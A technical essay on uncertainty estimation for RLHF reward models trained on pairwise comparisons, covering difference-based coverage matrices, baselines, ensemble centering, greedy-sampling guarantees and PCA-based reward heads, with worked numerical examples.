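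The more recent *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio of this kind. It defines coverage as the average of π(y|x)/π_D(y|x) over the responses of the target policy π, where π_D is the policy that produced the data, and cites a bound on the loss proportional to this coverage divided by √n. The coverage ratio is a reasonable single-response measure, and unlike AdvPO's measure, it conditions on the prompt. AdvPO pools embeddings from all prompts in one matrix, so a feature that varies only between prompts looks well covered.

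Zhan and colleagues also prove two lower bounds, one for data that covers each step of a sequence and one for data that covers whole sequences. Data might cover each step well while rarely containing the full sequence. If a policy is twice as likely as the data to make its choice at each of ten steps, it can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. Theorem 2 shows that limiting the ratio at each step to C is not enough, because for some data distribution, every algorithm loses at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1) on some problem, however many comparisons it has. Theorem 3 limits the ratio for whole sequences to C and gives a lower bound of order √((C − 1)/n) for large n, which shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. For language models, these results count against measuring coverage token by token, but not against single-response coverage, because the ratio in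 Theorem 3 is itself a single-response measure.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A Gaussian process treats the reward as a random function f, with a covariance k(a,b) between the rewards of any two responses a and b. The variance of a reward gap is

Var(f(a) − f(b)) = k(a,a) + k(b,b) − 2k(a,b).

Estimating uncertainty separately for a and b uses the first two terms but ignores the third, the covariance term. Suppose the rewards of two responses are independent, each with a variance of 1, and we then learn the gap between them exactly. Each reward now has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is also 0.5, so the gap has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Each reward on its own still has a standard deviation of 0.71, even though we know which response is better.

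Real labels are noisy choices, so the covariances after training require an approximation, but the formula for the gap stays the same. With a linear reward and k(a,b) = e_aᵀA⁻¹e_b, the formula reduces to (e_a − e_b)ᵀA⁻¹(e_a − e_b), the squared score of the difference vector.

The formula also cancels the uncertainty that two responses share because of their prompt. Adding a constant to both variances and the covariance leaves the variance of the gap unchanged, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. In the earlier example, the prompt part contributed 10 to the uncertainty of each response, and the other parts contributed 1 and 3, so the variances are 101 and 109. If the other parts are independent, the covariance is 100, and the gap has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with single-response scores above 10.

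Neural dueling bandits apply the same idea to a whole network, using the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters in place of the embedding. Each comparison adds the outer product of the gradient difference with itself to the matrix, and the vector being scored is also a difference between two gradients. In extremely wide networks, the gradients barely change during training, so the method becomes the kernel version, with the neural tangent kernel as the initial covariance.

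Networks of ordinary width are harder to analyze. Theorem A.2 of Zhu and colleagues uses a matrix of gradient differences, but its bound contains an extra term that grows with the curvature of the reward as a function of its parameters. This term is zero for a linear head, but for other rewards it doesn't shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can remove it. The theorem also evaluates the gradients at the true parameters, so a designer would have to use the fitted parameters instead.

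### Recent theory and greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, question whether an algorithm needs confidence bounds. Greedy sampling uses the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, without adjusting the estimate for uncertainty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each response is between e^(−η) and e^η times as likely as it was under the starting policy, where η = 1/β. If the data cover the starting policy, they therefore also cover the greedy policy. Errors in the estimated reward also reduce performance less than they would without the KL penalty, because the loss grows with the square of the error. To come within ε of the optimum, greedy sampling needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for pessimism without a KL penalty.

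The choice of unit still matters because the number of comparisons required under the Bradley–Terry model includes the factor 6η·e^(2η+1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. A reward range of 5 points with a KL weight of 1 corresponds to η = 5. The guarantee is too weak to help when a policy moves far from its starting point, which is when overoptimization is a problem.

In their online analysis, Wu and colleagues also measure uncertainty on gaps. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, set the definition beside its counterpart for judges who grade responses. Let h be the difference between two candidate reward functions. If judges grade single responses, the uncertainty is the largest value of

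|h(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ h(x_i,y_i)²)

over all pairs of candidates. If they compare responses, it is the largest value of

|h(x,y) − h(x,y′)| / √(λ + Σ (h(x_i,y_i) − h(x_i,y_i′))²).

For linear rewards, and apart from how λ enters, one definition corresponds to building A from single responses and scoring a single response, and the other to building A from differences and scoring a difference. Each has the same kind of object in its numerator and denominator. By this standard, the basic method of Zhang and colleagues applies the formula for grades to comparison data.

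The newest results rely less on the definition of uncertainty for comparisons. Wang and colleagues improve the guarantee for greedy sampling so that it no longer depends on the eluder dimension, a complexity measure that adds up these uncertainties over time. Over T rounds, the total loss is now at most of order η·e^(2η)·log T·log(N_R T/δ), where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions. The alternative algorithm still uses gap uncertainty. It adds a bonus for uncertain responses and has the better guarantee once η is large.

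They tested the trade-off in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower loss than the bonus method for small and moderate η, but the bonus method eventually did better as η rose toward 2,000. The simulated judges graded single responses, so the experiment helps show when an algorithm needs an uncertainty estimate, but not which unit suits comparisons. In Wu and colleagues' own simulation, which used comparisons and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher cumulative loss than a method that scored each response's difference from the starting policy's average embedding.

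### Objections

The guarantees contain constants that grow exponentially with the range of rewards. In the lemma of Zhu and colleagues, the required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², so raising the largest possible reward gap from 3 to 6 multiplies that number by about 335. Even with gaps of at most 3, the error bound is discouraging for real datasets. With 62,000 comparisons and an embedding of length 4,096, √(D/n)/γ is about 5.7. The root-mean-square value of √(dᵀM⁻¹d) over the training pairs is √4,096 = 64 when λ is negligible. The error bound for a typical training pair is the product of the two, about 364 times C, while the true gap is at most 3.

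The lemma therefore doesn't give a calibrated error bar for a language model. The exponential factor arises because labels on pairs with large reward gaps carry little information, and it affects all methods that learn from Bradley–Terry labels. AdvPO's bound also divides by the smallest slope, and the single-response bound that Huang and colleagues cite contains e^(2R), where R is the largest reward. A designer who tunes the strength of the penalty no longer uses the theoretical constant anyway. The theory still provides the shape of the confidence region, which depends on the matrix.

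The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. People disagree with one another, and their preferences can form cycles that no single reward reproduces. In that case θ* is merely the best-fitting set of weights, and the usual formula for its uncertainty is off. The corrected large-sample covariance is

H⁻¹SH⁻¹, with S = Σ (1 − p_i)² d_i d_iᵀ,

where p_i is again the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. (The formula requires H to be invertible.) Both matrices consist of difference vectors, because the training loss depends only on gaps even if people's preferences don't. A wrong preference model can therefore make the scores too large or too small, but it gives no information about an undetermined direction and no reason to count midpoints.

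Wu and colleagues also analyze general preference models, which drop the reward, assign a probability P(x,y,y′) directly to each pair of responses, and can represent cycles. The uncertainty still depends on the prompt and the two responses together. With η = 1, this generality raises the factor in their bound on the number of comparisons from about 120 to about 95,000.

The assumption of a fixed embedding is a more serious concern. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training changed the embedding in InstructGPT's reward model. Such training can stretch the difference vectors along directions that predict the labels, and a matrix computed afterwards would then overstate how well the data cover those directions. AdvPO and methods with joint encodings have the same problem because they also compute their scores from the trained embedding.

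A matrix of single responses would not catch unfamiliar text that the difference matrix misses. A garbled summary may receive an embedding that means little, and its difference from a normal summary may happen to lie in a well-covered direction. The difference score would then be low for a reward that nobody should trust. The single-response score would also be low, since for the same vector it is never more than √2 times the difference score. If single responses detect unfamiliar text better, it must be because they raise fewer false alarms, by giving low uncertainty to directions that no comparison has tested and no policy can exploit.

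## Whether a single response can have an uncertainty of its own

A response has its own embedding, but comparison labels only measure its reward relative to that of another response. The uncertainty of a single response's reward may therefore be undefined without a reference point. Several methods estimate it anyway, which is justified under some conditions.

### The reference vector

A coverage matrix built from differences contains only λ along an undetermined direction. An embedding with a component a in that direction therefore has a squared score of at least a²/λ, however many comparisons of the same kind there are. Designers often choose λ just to keep the matrix invertible, yet it can largely determine the uncertainty of a single response.

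Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector b from the embeddings. The subtraction lowers every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, θ̂·b, so the policy with the highest estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty changes. If a response and the reference have the same component along an undetermined direction, that component cancels. This is why, in their two-response example, the score of (1,1) grows without limit as λ shrinks but the score of the difference does not.

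Their guarantee for pessimism holds for any b, but its size depends on b. Setting b to zero gives the usual coverage factor from offline reinforcement learning, where each recorded action comes with its own reward. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting b to the most common embedding in the data.

One reference vector for all prompts is enough when the penalty applies to a policy's average embedding, but it is less effective when the penalty applies to individual responses. In the earlier rice and wifi example, the prompt coordinates are 10 and −10, so a reference midway between them leaves a prompt component of size 10 in every response. Canceling that component requires a separate reference for each prompt.

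Zhu and colleagues also require the weights in θ to sum to zero, which makes the true θ unique. If every response has its own coordinate, this only fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward without changing the comparisons. With shared features, it can also restrict how rewards differ. In the example with (1,1) and (1,0), the first weight would have to be minus the second, so comparisons that test only the second weight would appear to determine the first as well.

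The uncertainty score of a single embedding e(x,y) uses the origin as its baseline. A linear head without a constant term gives the zero vector a reward of exactly 0 for every θ, so the score is the uncertainty in the reward difference between the response and a hypothetical one whose embedding is zero. No one needs to have written or judged such a response.

### What the scores do to a policy

The matrices from the earlier worked example, with 100 identical pairs and λ = 1, give these scores:

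| Scored vector | Matrix from differences | Matrix from single responses |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.005 | 0.0995 |
| (1,1) minus baseline (1,0) | 0.0995 | 0.140 |
| (3,0) | 3.0 | 0.297 |
| (3,0) minus baseline (1,0) | 2.0 | 0.198 |

Suppose the first coordinate counts citations, the reward model has an untested weight of 0.3 on it, and the policy maximizes reward minus the score. Moving from (1,0) to (3,0) raises the reward by 0.6. With the difference matrix and the baseline, the move raises the score by 2.0, so the policy stays at one citation. With the single-response matrix, the score rises by only 0.198, for a net gain of about 0.4. Both increases are proportional to the number of added citations, so with the single-response matrix the policy would keep adding them until the KL penalty stopped it.

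A stronger penalty would help, but the multiplier would have to exceed 3 with 100 pairs and 30 with 10,000, because the single-response score keeps shrinking as pairs are added. With the difference matrix, any multiplier above 0.3 is enough in both cases.

Using the difference matrix without a baseline causes another problem. The response (1,0) then has a penalty of 1.0 and (0,0) has none. Dropping the only citation lowers the reward by 0.3 but removes the penalty of 1.0, so the policy drops it. But the data contain no more evidence about dropping a citation than about adding one. If the penalty is measured from (1,0) instead, it is 1.0 for either change.

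Without a baseline, the raw penalties also obscure uncertainty that matters. The penalties for (1,1) and (1,0) are 1.005 and 1.0, which differ by only 0.005, but the uncertainty of the gap between (1,1) and (1,0) is 0.0995.

If the first coordinate encodes the topic of the prompt instead, no response to that prompt can have the embedding (3,0). Subtracting (1,0) then removes the irrelevant 1.0 and leaves 0.0995 for (1,1). Subtracting the baseline works in both cases because it cancels what the two responses share and keeps what the policy changes, provided the baseline is a response to the same prompt.

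### Confidence intervals for one response

If the difference vectors span the embedding space, every direction is determined, so the variance of a single response's reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate and the effect of λ disappears. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make this assumption in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They also let judges differ in reliability, and widen the intervals because that reliability is estimated. Their interval for one reward is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of √(eᵀSe/n), where e is the response's embedding, S/n is the estimated covariance of θ̂ and n is the number of comparisons.

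In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals for the weights contained the true value 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600, while their average length fell from 2.55 to 1.26. Intervals for the rewards of particular responses also had close to nominal coverage, so a single response can have a well-calibrated uncertainty of its own.

But the simulation satisfies the assumption by design. Its features are s²a, a²s and sa, where s is the prompt and a is the response, so all three depend on the response. A fourth feature that depended only on the prompt, such as s², would cancel in every difference vector and violate the assumption.

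One approach to comparing responses from different language models treats them as independent and adds the variances of their rewards. But the error lies in the estimated parameters θ̂, which both rewards share whichever models wrote the responses, so this sum leaves out the covariance term in the Gaussian-process formula for the difference between two rewards. When the responses are not treated as independent, the same approach adds the two standard errors instead, which gives a valid upper bound that can be very loose.

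*RewardUQ* also adds two separate widths. It puts an interval around each reward, then bounds the preference probability by subtracting the lowest plausible reward of one response from the highest of the other, and vice versa. The next table applies all three rules to (1,1) and (1,0), using the difference matrix, intervals that extend one score in each direction, and an estimated gap of 0.5, which gives a predicted preference of 62%.

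| Rule | Uncertainty of the gap | Range of preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Score the difference vector | 0.0995 | 60–65% |
| Add the variances | 1.42 | 29–87% |
| Add the widths | 2.00 | 18–92% |

Adding widths never makes the interval too narrow, because by the triangle inequality the uncertainty of a difference is at most the sum of the two separate uncertainties. Adding variances can make the interval too narrow as well as too wide. For the encodings (1,0) and (−1,0), the difference has an uncertainty of 2.0, but adding variances gives 1.41.

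Intervals that are too wide are easy to miss. *RewardUQ* doesn't penalize excess width when it measures calibration, because it measures only how far a lower bound lies above the observed frequency or an upper bound lies below it. Its separate ranking score gives credit for correct predictions when the two responses' intervals don't overlap. But in this example the intervals overlap unless the gap between the two rewards exceeds 2.0, about 20 times the gap's actual uncertainty.

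*RewardUQ*'s mixed score applies a matrix built from differences between responses to a single response. This is algebraically valid. Under a Gaussian prior on θ with variance 1/λ, the score is the approximate posterior standard deviation of that response's reward, and anyone who believes the prior should accept it. But along a direction the preference data don't determine, the posterior equals the prior, and few designers would defend their λ as a belief about, for example, how much people value citations. Scoring the difference between two responses' embeddings with the same matrix would give the uncertainty of their reward gap with almost no extra computation.

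### Offsets in ensembles

Ensembles can have the same problem even without a coverage matrix. Suppose three reward models score responses A and B as (2,1), (5,4) and (−1,−2). The standard deviation is 3 for each response, but A scores 1 point above B in every model. The models differ only in the free level of the prompt, so all three predict a 73% preference for A and would lead to the same choice between the responses.

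Another response, C, scores 1, 4 and 0 under the three models. This is one point below A under the first two models and one point above A under the third.

| Response | Scores | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum | Gaps from A | Mean minus standard deviation of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, −1 | −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 4, −2 | −2 | −2 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 4, 0 | −0.41 | 0 | −1, −1, 1 | −1.49 |

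Both cautious rules choose C when applied to the raw scores, although two of the three models score it below A. C has the smallest standard deviation, 2.08, because the third model's relatively high score for C partly offsets its low overall level for the prompt. The same rules rank C last when applied to the gaps from A. The plain mean avoids the problem because the models' different levels average to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt.

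Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that different free levels make the median and minimum of an ensemble meaningless. They add a centering penalty,

η(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))²,

to the loss on each pair, with η small. The penalty pulls the average reward of each pair toward zero. It would pull all three models toward (0.5, −0.5) for A and B, and the spurious spread would disappear. They use no such penalty for models trained on labels of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, because those labels determine the level.

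With a linear head, the centering penalty also adds curvature to the loss. The sum of the two rewards is 2θ·m, where m is the pair's midpoint, so the penalty adds 8η·mmᵀ. With η = 1/8 and evenly matched pairs, the total curvature per pair is ¼ddᵀ + mmᵀ, where d is the difference between the two encodings. This is exactly half of what the pair contributes to the single-response matrix, so there is a loss that justifies counting midpoints. But the midpoints enter because the designer wants each pair's rewards to average zero, and the judges' choices provide no evidence that they should.

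Centering can remove disagreement between reward models about exploitable directions. Suppose half the pairs have no citations in either response and the other half have five in each. A nonzero citation weight would give the two groups different average rewards, so centering pulls the weight toward zero. Three models that began with weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 would come to agree, even though the labels provide no evidence about the citation weight. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the weights. For a response with ten more citations than the baseline, the three models would give gaps of 3, −2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

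*RewardUQ* centers its ensembles and calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Its Bayesian linear head has only a penalty on weight size, so the head's score still includes uncertainty about the reward level.

Neither centering nor a baseline helps if all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, and differences in their arbitrary reward levels cannot explain this. Ensembles improved results, and taking the mean of the rewards was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them, even though centering had made the more cautious rules meaningful.

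Still, an assistant trained against an ensemble came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. These equal shares don't prove that the labels contain no information about lists, since the responses within a pair may differ in format. But the ensemble members extrapolated in the same direction, so the ensemble's measured uncertainty was low.

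*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) illustrates reward uncertainty with ten reward models, trained identically on the same data, that gave widely different scores to a response about who created Superman. Scores for one response can't show how much of this spread is specific to the answer and how much comes from the baseline each model gives to all answers to that prompt. Separating the two would require each model's difference in score between this response and another answer to the same question.

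Their theory measures uncertainty on the difference between the new policy and the reference policy, but it assumes that errors for different responses are independent, so shared errors don't cancel. If 10 percentage points of probability move from B to A in the example of the three models above, the variance of the change in reward is 0.1² × (9 + 9 − 2 × 9) = 0. Setting the covariance to zero instead gives a variance of 0.18, or a standard deviation of 0.42.

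Banerjee and Gopalan also give a formula for the best policy under a KL constraint weighted by the reward's variance σ²(x,y):

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r̂(x,y)/(βσ²(x,y))),

where π₀ is the reference policy. Take two responses that are equally likely under π₀, with rewards of 2 and 1, variances of 2 and 0.5, and β = 1. The exponents are 1 and 2, which favors the second response. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes no predicted preference, but the exponents become 0 and −2, which favors the first.

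The formula omits a constant ν(x), which comes from requiring the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one. The numerator should be r̂(x,y) − ν(x). The overall normalization cannot absorb this constant, because the variance it is divided by differs between responses. With ν(x) included, shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount shifts ν(x) equally and leaves the policy unchanged. The correct solution therefore already contains a baseline for each prompt.

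### Choosing a baseline

Subtracting the same baseline from all responses to a prompt doesn't change how they rank by estimated reward, but the choice of baseline can change how they rank after an uncertainty penalty, as in the four-response problem from the previous section.

A chosen response from the preference data answers the same prompt, and a judge has compared it with at least one alternative. AdvPO can use such responses as references. But they exist only for prompts in the dataset, and their peculiarities affect every score measured against them. For example, if the chosen response has five citations, a response with none will look uncertain.

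The average embedding of the reference policy's responses can be estimated for any prompt by generating several responses. With a linear head, the reward of this average embedding is the reference policy's average reward, so the score measures uncertainty about the improvement over that policy, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to replace it. The average of k independent samples has 1/k of the variance of a single sample, so a few samples give a noisy baseline.

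Some training algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), already sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare each reward with the group's mean reward. The group's mean embedding could serve as a baseline without sampling more responses, but it changes as the policy changes. Suppose a group has four responses, some with one citation and some with three, and the difference matrix assigns each citation an uncertainty of 1.0.

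| Responses with three citations | Mean number of citations | Penalty for one citation | Penalty for three citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the penalty discourages the extra citations. It is neutral once half the group has them, and after that it pushes the remaining responses to add citations too. When all four responses have three citations, every penalty is zero. With a fixed baseline of one citation, each response would still have a penalty of 2.0. A penalty measured from the group mean therefore doesn't measure drift in the whole policy, though the group mean may be a good baseline for rewards.

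Another option is to fix the distribution of opponents instead of a vector. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2025) use the contextual Borda function, which is the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random from all possible responses. For a given prompt, the response with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score. To estimate this score, they choose a prompt and a response, draw a random opponent and record which response wins. Kernel ridge regression then gives each response an estimated score and an uncertainty of its own.

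The best argument for counting single responses in comparison data is that, with random opponents, each win or loss works like a noisy grade of the tested response. If the two responses in an ordinary pair are independent draws from one policy, each can serve as the other's random opponent. A linear regression of wins and losses on embeddings then gives exactly the single-response matrix.

But the regression estimates how often a response beats opponents like those in the data. If every response is compared with one that has the same number of citations, citations appear to have no effect on winning. The regression would give this estimate low uncertainty, but the estimate would not predict what happens when a policy adds citations that the opposing response lacks.

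Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a uniformly random opponent is also useless for language models, because a random string of tokens loses to almost anything. If random text has a reward of −10, responses with rewards of 0 and 2 beat it 99.995% and 99.999% of the time. Mehta and colleagues therefore draw opponents from the supervised fine-tuned policy, the language model before preference training. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, the same two responses win 50% and 88% of the time.

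The scale still flattens at the top. Increasing a reward from 5 to 8 raises the chance of beating that opponent only from 99.3% to 99.97%. This limits what a policy can gain by exploiting an overestimated reward, but it also makes very good responses hard to distinguish. For language models, Mehta and colleagues return to combining separate bounds for the response and its opponent, so errors common to both don't cancel. *RewardUQ* adopts this rule from them.

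### Grades and anchor labels

If judges grade responses one at a time, the reward has a level that data determine. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show how little grading this takes in principle. They start from a Gaussian reward model, in which a response's value varies around a mean r with standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first of two responses is

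Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Comparisons still don't determine the level of r, and now they don't determine its scale either, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% preference for the first response, as do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Fang and colleagues state this for one additive constant and one factor applied to every response, but when both responses in each pair share a prompt, the constant and the factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the preference probabilities.

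They resolve the ambiguity with two anchor labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

We can calculate r and s for one response without using a second. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the response exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If it exceeds the first threshold only 69% of the time, r is still 1 but s is 2.

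The error bound has separate terms for the number of comparisons and the number of anchored responses, so even a very large number of comparisons cannot make up for too few anchored responses.

In the experiments, Fang and colleagues made the anchors by scoring responses with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge and cutting the scores at two quantiles. If the scoring model learned only from comparisons within prompts, the levels of its scores are partly arbitrary, and so are the anchors. The anchors also contain no disagreement between judges, because each comes from a single score. The anchor loss would therefore push a model that predicted those scores perfectly toward s = 0, even for responses on which people are sharply divided.

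A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% as the Gaussian model without anchors, and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors. The anchors also bring in knowledge from other models, so the gain may not come from better identification. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model reached 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for the version with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge.

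Fang and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of s improved best-of-n selection. During PPO, the anchored models maintained their performance, while the Gaussian model without anchors quickly degraded.

Their s measures disagreement among judges, not a lack of data. It should stay large for a divisive response no matter how many labels one collects, and it may be small for a kind of response that nobody has labeled. A method that is pessimistic about poorly covered responses therefore still needs a coverage score, though when the data are grades, the single-response matrix is the right one to use for that score.

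Even when responses are graded individually, knowing a response's reward is different from knowing how much a change would affect it. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, a constant 1 for the level and the number of citations, with λ = 1 and a noise variance of 1 in each grade. Twenty grades of responses with one citation each produce the matrix [21, 20; 20, 21]. The uncertainty is then 0.22 for the reward of another such response, but 0.72 for the effect of adding one citation. If ten of the graded responses have no citations and ten have five, the matrix is [21, 50; 50, 251], and the uncertainty about the effect of an added citation falls to 0.09.

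## Which directions real preference datasets cover

If the two responses in a training pair never differ along a direction that the policy can move in, the policy can exploit whatever weight the reward model happens to have in that direction. How often this happens depends on which differences between paired responses the existing datasets contain.

### Reading the eigenvalues

The matrix Σ ddᵀ has a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, its eigenvectors w_j. The eigenvalue of w_j is

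ℓ_j = Σ (w_j·d_i)²,

the sum of squared differences along w_j over all training pairs. After adding λI, the uncertainty score of a vector v is

u(v) = √(Σ (v·w_j)² / (λ + ℓ_j)),

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors. A large eigenvalue marks a contrast that annotators often saw, and an eigenvalue near zero marks one they practically never saw.

Suppose λ = 1 and a dataset has 10,000 pairs. Every pair differs by 1 along w₁, 1% of pairs differ by 1 along w₂, and none differ along w₃. The eigenvalues are 10,000, 100 and 0, and their eigenvectors score 0.01, 0.10 and 1. A response that differs from the baseline by 3 along w₁ and by 0.5 along w₃ scores 0.50, nearly all of it from w₃.

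Eigenvalues are unlikely to be exactly zero in real data, because with more pairs than dimensions, almost every direction picks up some incidental variation. An eigenvalue is therefore small or large only relative to how far the policy's responses can move along the same direction. Its value also depends on how the network scales its embedding.

### Decomposed Reward Models

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed such eigenvectors for about 550,000 preference pairs, including human-labelled pairs from Anthropic HH and GPT-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The embeddings came from two existing reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, and from gemma-2-9b-it, a language model not trained as a reward model.

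Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Luo and colleagues applied it to the chosen-minus-rejected vectors and used each resulting direction as the weights of a separate linear head. They call the collection Decomposed Reward Models. PCA doesn't determine whether a direction or its opposite is better, so they took 50 components with both signs, for a total of 100 heads.

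The heads were tested on RewardBench and on RPR, a benchmark of preferences that depend on a stated criterion such as humor. The table compares the best of the 100 heads for Gemma-2B-RM with a single head trained on the same data. Lower-numbered heads have larger eigenvalues.

| Test | Trained head | Best PCA head | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 0 |
| RPR, overall | 71.4% | 73.5% | 0 |
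| RPR, user-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| RPR, linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| RPR, humor | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| RPR, scientific rigor | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |

These figures overstate how well the PCA heads perform, because the best head was chosen using the test results. Some RPR categories have only about 80 examples. With 80 examples, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%. The 96.4% for humor is too high to be luck, but luck could explain some of the smaller gains.

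A second experiment avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues weighted the 100 heads by how well each fitted five examples from a category. They did the same with 100 random heads.

| Embedding from | Trained head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

For the two reward models, the table shows the better of two kinds of random head. With Gemma-2B-RM, random heads gain 13.4 points over the trained head and PCA heads gain 18.6, so most of the improvement comes from using a few examples to choose among many directions. PCA heads do better than random heads in all three cases, and PCA matters most for gemma-2-9b-it, where random heads do worse than the trained head. Luo and colleagues describe their 26% improvement for gemma-2-9b-it as relative to the trained head,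 but it is relative to random heads. The gain over the trained head is 5 points.

### What centering removes

Standard PCA first subtracts the average vector, and Luo and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which do this. Here the average vector μ is the mean of the differences d (chosen minus rejected), so it points toward whatever chosen responses have more of. Subtracting μ changes the matrix from Σ ddᵀ to Σ ddᵀ − nμμᵀ.

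Suppose 50 pairs have the difference vector (1,1) and another 50 have (1,−1). The uncentered matrix has 100 in both diagonal entries, while the centered matrix has 0 in the first and 100 in the second. Annotators chose the response with more of the first feature in all 100 comparisons, but centering makes that feature look untested.

For most real features, the loss is much smaller. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If each such pair is coded as +1 when the chosen response has the formatting and −1 when the rejected one does, the average is 0.31, so centering removes 0.31², or about 10%, of the variation among these pairs. For a feature that wins 95% of the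 time, it would remove 81%. Losses of that size are more likely in the embedding of a trained reward model, because training separates chosen from rejected responses.

A coverage matrix should therefore use uncentered differences. Randomly swapping the two responses in each pair also works, because it brings the average difference close to zero and leaves every ddᵀ unchanged.

Centering also affects what the components mean. Luo and colleagues argue that PCA approximates preference learning, but their derivation doesn't go through. For small reward gaps, 1 − σ(θ·d) is approximately ½ − θ·d/4. With a penalty λ|θ|² on the weights, the optimum of the average log-likelihood then satisfies

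(¼S + 2λI)θ = ½μ,

where S is the average of ddᵀ. If μ is zero, the only solution is θ = 0. Luo and colleagues obtain an eigenvector equation because they write the coefficient of θ·d as an unspecified constant c, and the equation has a nonzero solution only if c is positive. Its actual value is −¼.

In this approximation, the labels affect the weights only through μ, which centering removes. The components therefore mainly describe how paired responses differ and depend little on which response annotators preferred. This makes them more useful for describing coverage than for listing human preferences. Head 0 probably matches the trained head because both reward models had already learned from preference data, so each model's embeddings of two responses differ most along a direction close to that of its own reward.

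The directions that raise the most concern about overoptimization are at the other end of the list. Gemma-2B has an embedding of length 2,048, and accuracy stopped improving at around 100 heads. Luo and colleagues did not work out what individual heads represent, and left open whether the last hundred capture noise or subtle preferences. Benchmark accuracy can't show which if the contrasts missing from the training pairs are also missing from the benchmark's pairs.

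### Readable features in preference pairs

An eigenvector is often hard to describe in words. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few active features, tends to give more readable directions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of seven datasets on the differences between response embeddings. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a given pair. A language model described each feature from example pairs, and another checked the description against 300 further pairs. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 of 32 PCA components of the same differences. This is a reason to be cautious about calling head 9 a humor direction.

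Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features that differ within pairs, from expressed preferences, the features that also predict the label. The next table gives examples. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the feature is active, and the last column is the change in a response's predicted win rate when the response has the feature, controlling for length. LMArena is a site where users compare chatbots. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment data in five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

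| Dataset | Feature | Prevalence | Win rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | 45% | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
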